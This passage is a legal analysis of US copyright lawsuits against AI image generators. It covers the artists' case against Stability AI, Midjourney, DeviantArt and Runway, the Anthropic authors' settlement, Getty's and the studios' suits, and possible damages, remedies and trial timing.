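Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each work on the list. *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), published by Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about publishing scams, calls this the largest recovery ever in a copyright infringement suit. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, gave final approval on July 20, 2026 and cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.6 million. This left about $3,127 for each claimed work, according to a calculation quoted by Writer Beware, and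 authors and publishers often split that amount.

Law firms filed two appeals in August and a class member filed a third, according to Writer Beware. The firms' appeals concern who shares in the lawyers' fees, while the class member also objected to the exclusion of unregistered books and the size of the payments. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website listed the first payments for the week of November 23, which suggests the appeals were not delaying them. That installment was about $2,203 per book, or roughly 70% of the total. Anthropic's stock market listing in November meant it had to pay the last $450 million within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026).

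The $3,000 figure is a poor guide to what the artists could receive. Anthropic paid it to settle claims over pirated books, after a judge had ruled in its favor on training, while the artists mainly object to training on pictures from the open web. If they lose on fair use, they may get nothing for that copying. The settlement also leaves claims over AI outputs unresolved, so it doesn't indicate what damages a generated copy of a painting might bring.

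Alsup's order certifying the class against Anthropic has limited weight as a precedent. Orrick doesn't have to follow it, and although Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit to review it, the case settled before the court decided whether to do so.

The defendants in the artists' case are also much smaller than Anthropic, so a settlement might involve less money or a cheaper concession, such as a promise to remove artists' work from future training data.

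### Destruction of copies and other remedies

Artists who can't get statutory damages may seek their actual losses and any profits the company made from infringing their work, but they might struggle to prove much of either. If a company earned $100 million in profit from a model trained on two billion pictures, an equal split would come to five cents a picture. An artist whose name or work played an unusually large part in sales could argue for more.

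On the trademark claims, the artists can seek Midjourney's profits and their own losses from confusion, but the $750 minimum doesn't apply. All the artists also want interest, starting January 13, 2023 for the original three companies and November 29, 2023 for Runway.

An order to destroy files or models could matter more to the companies than damages. The Copyright Act allows a judge to order the destruction, or other reasonable disposal, of infringing copies and of articles used to reproduce them. If the artists prove only that Stability AI unlawfully downloaded their pictures, the obvious order would cover the training files. If they prove that a model contains their works, Orrick could consider ordering the company to destroy the model itself. He wouldn't have to, and might prefer damages or a limit on future use if only a few pictures among billions can be recovered from the model.

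Midjourney keeps its models on its own computers, so an order against it could have an immediate effect. But an order against Stability AI or Runway wouldn't erase the copies of Stable Diffusion that other people have already downloaded.

The *Bartz* settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files and copies made from them, but not to destroy any model. According to the Authors Guild, Anthropic said that none of its commercially released language models was trained on those files.

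The artists also asked Orrick to consider an injunction, an order to stop the conduct they complain about. He would not grant one automatically, even if they proved infringement. They would also have to show that money is not enough and that an order would be fair to both sides and to the public.

### What would remain without a class

If Orrick refuses to certify a class, the eight artists can keep suing over their own works. He could also certify a narrower class, such as one limited to registered pictures that Midjourney kept after filtering LAION-400M, or decide certain questions for everyone and leave damages to individual suits.

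Without a class, the companies would have much less reason to settle for a large sum. Suppose the eight artists have 200 eligible works in total. If they won against one company, they would receive $150,000 at the statutory minimum or $600,000 at the *Bartz* rate. That might not cover the cost of the experts, though the total could reach $30 million if the infringement were found to be willful. The companies have also said they will seek lawyers' fees if they win, which is a serious risk for eight individuals.

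Other artists could still sue, but few would have enough registered works to justify the expense. The Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal in the Copyright Office, can award up to $30,000, but a company can refuse to take part.

Some artists could also run out of time to sue. Artists normally have three years to bring a copyright claim. A proposed class action pauses that deadline for the people it would cover, but the time starts running again if the judge refuses to certify the class. They can then use the extra time to sue individually, but not to start another class action. Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat* reports that Anthropic is already using the three-year limit against authors who left its settlement to sue on their own. In the artists' case, the companies could make the same argument against anyone whose work was only in a dataset that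 the complaint first mentioned in February 2026. Earlier versions of the complaint may not have paused the deadline for those artists.

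## Other lawsuits over image generators that could be tried first

When Orrick had scheduled the trial for April 5, 2027, *Andersen* looked likely to be the first US jury trial over an image generator, since Getty Images' case against Stability AI was set for nine months later. *Andersen* was the first suit that artists brought over these products, but now that its trial has been postponed, another case could be tried first. Of the four cases below, only Getty's has a known trial date.

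| Plaintiffs and defendants | Works | Main claims | Class action? | Next decisive date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight artists v. Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway | Paintings, comics and photographs | Copying in training, models as copies, inducement, trademark claims against Midjourney | Proposed | Hearing on September 29, 2027 |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI | More than 12 million photographs | Copying in training, similar outputs, trademark claims over watermarks | No | Hearing on July 13, 2027; jury trial on January 18, 2028 |
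| Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. v. Midjourney | Films, shows and their characters | Copying in training, pictures and videos of characters | No | No known trial date |
| Evox Productions v. Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt | At least 100,000 car photographs | Copying in training | Apparently not | None known |

### Getty Images and its catalog

Getty sued Stability AI in August 2025 in the same court as the artists' case, after an earlier suit in Delaware, and the case went to Judge Trina Thompson. In a *Joint Case Management Statement and Rule 26(f) Report* that November, Getty said Stability AI had copied more than 12 million pictures and their captions from Getty's websites, and more from its customers' sites. Getty also claims that Stable Diffusion produces pictures too similar to Getty's. Some of these carry imitation Getty watermarks, which Getty calls both false copyright information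 and a misuse of its trademarks. Stability AI's main defense is fair use.

Stability AI asked Thompson to dismiss everything except the direct infringement claim, and on April 23, 2026 she let most of the case go ahead. According to Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026), she found that Getty had plausibly alleged that buyers would be confused, and that its name was well known enough to support a claim for dilution, which means weakening a famous trademark. Bloomberg Law lists the copyright, trademark and unfair competition claims as surviving but doesn't mention the false copyright information claim, so she may have dismissed it.

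The trademark ruling does little for the artists, because Getty is defending a famous company name rather than an artistic style.

Getty says in the joint statement that its case "is not a class action," so it doesn't have to show that thousands of copyright owners have enough in common, or find and notify them. It can search its own records for the pictures and match them to Stability AI's files. It also has a head start from its London case, where Stability AI didn't contest training on 17 of Getty's works.

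But Getty doesn't own its whole catalog. It owns the pictures its staff took and those whose copyright it bought, and it licenses the rest from hundreds of partner companies and hundreds of thousands of photographers. The Copyright Act lets a licensee sue over a picture only if its license is exclusive. Getty will therefore have to sort its pictures by contract as well as by registration, and it may seek damages on only a small fraction of the 12 million.

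Getty probably has better evidence of market harm than the artists do. It already sells licenses, and it offers its own image generator, made with the AI company Bria, which it says it trained only on licensed pictures. It pays the people whose work it used. This licensing business gives Getty a good answer to the objection that lost training fees are a circular kind of harm, but it is less helpful to an illustrator who has never received an offer for training rights.

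In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Case Management and Scheduling Order* (2025) sets a deadline of March 12, 2027 for summary judgment motions, which Judge Thompson will hear by July 13. Getty and Stability AI had suggested starting the trial on November 1, 2027, but she chose January 18, 2028. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025) lists February 9 as the last day of the trial, almost three weeks before the earliest likely start of a trial in *Andersen*.

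Thompson's date looks fairly firm. Under her order, the parties can't change the schedule by agreement, and a conflict with a court date set after hers isn't a good enough reason to move it. The order ends with an unexplained date, August 14, 2028, which is three years after Getty served its complaint. Federal judges have to report civil cases open for more than three years, so she may have been noting her own deadline.

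The case might still never go to trial, because Thompson could decide all of it on fair use in 2027 or the parties could settle. She gave them until October 19, 2026 to try mediation, in which a neutral person helps the two sides negotiate.

### The studios and their characters

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in Los Angeles on June 11, 2025, and asked for a jury in their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025). Warner Bros. sued Midjourney on September 4. In November, Judge John Kronstadt combined the two cases "for all purposes, including trial", according to PacerMonitor's *Warner Bros Entertainment Inc et al v Midjourney, Inc*.

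The studios say Midjourney trained on their films and shows, and that its service makes pictures and videos of Darth Vader, Spider-Man, the Minions and Shrek. They allege that a subscriber can get one of their characters from a simple prompt that doesn't identify it, according to Sterne Kessler's *AI IP Year in Review The Media Empire Strikes Back*.

The studios have a simpler case against Midjourney than the artists have. Copyright can protect a distinctive character, not just the film or comic in which it appears. The studios can compare a generated Darth Vader with the original without proving that the model contains a copy of anything. It may not matter whether Midjourney's model was trained on a film or on fan art of him, since the fan art copies him too. Rutkowski can't make this argument about his fantasy landscapes, but Andersen comes closer because she draws the same young woman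 in strip after strip.

The studios will probably still have to argue each alleged infringement separately, because generated pictures vary in how they differ from the originals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*.

In its *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* with Disney and Universal (2025), Midjourney said that its training was fair use and that its users, not the company, make the pictures. It said users had made more than one billion pictures, most of which had nothing to do with the studios, and that some of the others were commentary or harmless fan art. It also said the studios had never used its procedure for reporting infringing pictures, and that many of their employees and contractors use Midjourney for work.

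In reply to the argument about users, the studios said Midjourney had blocked videos of some of their characters after it launched its video feature, then removed the block about two months later. If they can prove this, it will be strong evidence that the company can control what its service produces.

#### The rulings and motions of 2026

*Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* (Atkins, 2026) reports that on June 15, 2026, Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin ordered the studios to hand over some data about their own use of AI but rejected Midjourney's broader requests. The order covered only AI used for pictures and videos meant for consumers. Midjourney asked Kronstadt to overturn that limit. It argued that the missing documents could reveal whether the studios do in private what they are suing Midjourney for, according to *Midjourney* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian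 technology site. The studios' lawyer, David Singer, had called the requests a fishing expedition.

Kronstadt seemed to take Midjourney's point seriously. At a hearing, he questioned the limits and suggested that the studios' AI work could bear on licensing markets and fair use, according to the Daily Journal's *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case*. If the studios have trained models on other people's pictures without paying, they will find it awkward to tell a jury that everyone should buy a license, a problem the artists are unlikely to have.

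Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026) reports that Midjourney's July motion, based on *Cox v. Sony*, argued that the company had neither displayed the studios' material nor encouraged users to produce it. The studios replied that their complaints contained many allegations about Midjourney's intent. They also said the motion ignored their claim of vicarious infringement, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026). Even if Midjourney wins this motion, it will still face the vicarious and direct infringement claims. Kronstadt had not ruled by mid-October.

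The order that would most interest the artists' lawyers came on September 29, when Richlin approved an agreement about Midjourney's training data. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) describes its main terms:

- Midjourney must give the studios' lawyers and experts a complete copy of the pictures and videos it used to train versions 4 through 8 of its image model, and its video model.
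- The copy must include captions, other information about the files, and any stored "embedding vectors", which are lists of numbers that describe what a picture shows.
- Midjourney must supply a list of contents, and a named person must swear that it has left nothing out. The studios can question that person.

The artists had much less success. Stability AI gave them no list of contents, and Cisneros limited them to Midjourney's LAION data. The studios' copy should include whatever Midjourney used for version 5.2, one of the versions in the artists' suit. But the copy is for the studios' lawyers and experts, so the artists would need a judge's permission to see it and would have to explain why they were asking after the main exchange of evidence in their own case.

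#### When the studios' case might reach a jury

Kronstadt set pretrial deadlines in late 2025, but no trial date is known. The parties expected a trial to take 14 court days. The studios wanted the last motions filed by December 21, 2026, while Midjourney wanted until March 29, 2027. If Kronstadt chose a deadline in that range, he could hold a trial in the second half of 2027, before Getty's.

That now looks optimistic. The studios had proposed finishing fact discovery by August 17, 2026, and Midjourney had proposed November 9. But the two sides didn't agree on how to copy the training data until late September. The files could total petabytes, and the studios' experts need time to study them.

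Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. and Midjourney may also settle. Their *Joint Report re Selection of Private Neutral* (2025) names Suzanne Segal, a retired judge, as mediator. Kronstadt gave them until August 19, 2026, to mediate, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Kronstadt order for Disney v. Midjourney to private mediation* (2025). Mediation evidently hadn't ended the case by then, since they were still arranging discovery six weeks later.

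### Evox's car photographs and two other cases

Evox Productions, which photographs cars, says Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt used at least 100,000 of its copyrighted pictures to train their generators, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. It sued in federal court in California, probably in mid-2026, judging by the article's Law360 number. A case that new is unlikely to reach a jury before Getty's.

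Evox has some of Getty's advantages, since it is one company with one kind of picture and presumably keeps good records of its work. Its photographs may get less help from the second fair use factor than the artists' paintings, because a plain picture of a car for sale leaves less room for invention. The case also involves DeviantArt. If Evox has evidence that DeviantArt trained on its pictures, that would support the artists' recent claim that DeviantArt did more than adopt someone else's model.

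Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are also suing MiniMax, the Chinese company behind Hailuo AI, which makes images and short videos. MiniMax advertises Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket", according to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises Inc. v. MiniMax* (2026). A federal judge refused to dismiss the case on May 22, 2026, Bloomberg Law reported in *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026). The case has no known trial date, and collecting evidence from companies in Shanghai and Singapore could slow it down.

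Andersen and Zhang could conceivably reach a jury sooner through their other suit, against Google. But the *Summary Judgment Calendar for AI copyright cases* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) listed the schedule in that suit as suspended in March, and Judge Lee had still not decided in October whether to certify a class.

### What another verdict or settlement would mean for the artists

Thompson's ruling on summary judgment could matter more to the artists than a verdict in her case. Her hearing comes 11 weeks before Orrick's and concerns the same company, many of the same models and the same defense. If she rules as quickly as the judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* did, Orrick will have her decision before September 29, 2027. He would surely read it, though he wouldn't have to follow it.

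A verdict for Getty could help the artists without deciding their case, because under *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979) a judge may stop a defendant from rearguing an issue it has already lost to someone else. If the *Getty* jury found that Stability AI had downloaded LAION's pictures onto computers in the United States, for example, the artists could ask Orrick to treat that as settled. They would need a final judgment and a verdict form showing what the jurors had decided. A finding on fair use would be harder to reuse, because harm to the market for stock photographs is weak evidence of harm to the market for fantasy paintings.

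If Stability AI won against Getty, the rule wouldn't stop the artists from arguing every point, because they took no part in that case. A finding against Stability AI wouldn't stop Runway, Midjourney or DeviantArt from arguing the same point either.

The studios could win against Midjourney without helping most of the artists. A jury might find that the company infringed by producing pictures of Shrek but not decide whether it could lawfully train on a painting. A ruling that Midjourney, rather than the user, makes each picture would help the artists more, especially Andersen if she can get the service to draw her character.

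A settlement in one of these other cases would not decide any of the issues before Orrick. Singer has said the studios don't want to shut Midjourney down and only want it to stop copying their films and shows. Midjourney could meet much of that demand by blocking requests for characters such as Darth Vader, but that would not help Rutkowski. If Stability AI paid Getty for a training license, the artists could cite the deal as evidence of a market for such licenses, but the company would answer that buying from one agency is much easier than buying from a million illustrators.

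The cases could also compete for the same money. If 1% of Getty's 12 million photographs qualified for statutory damages, Stability AI would owe $90 million at the minimum of $750 each. Evox could add $75 million if all 100,000 of its pictures qualified. Getty says Stability AI has raised hundreds of millions of dollars from investors, but the company may not still have all of it.

Midjourney told the court that it had a few dozen employees and had funded itself, but Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* puts its 2024 revenue at about $300 million. If the studios proved willful infringement of 500 works, the maximum award would be $75 million, a quarter of that revenue. Midjourney has made an insurance claim over the Disney and Universal suit. If the same policy covers the artists' case, the studios could use up much of the insurance money first.

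The artists may regret having asked for more time, because plaintiffs who win early can usually start collecting early. If one of the companies went bankrupt in the United States, the artists' claims against it would stop automatically, and they would have to share whatever was left after any secured lenders were paid with the other creditors. They could continue their claims against the other three companies.

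Getty has also asked Thompson to order the destruction of every version of Stable Diffusion trained on its pictures without permission. If she agreed, the artists would get one of the things they most want without winning their own case.
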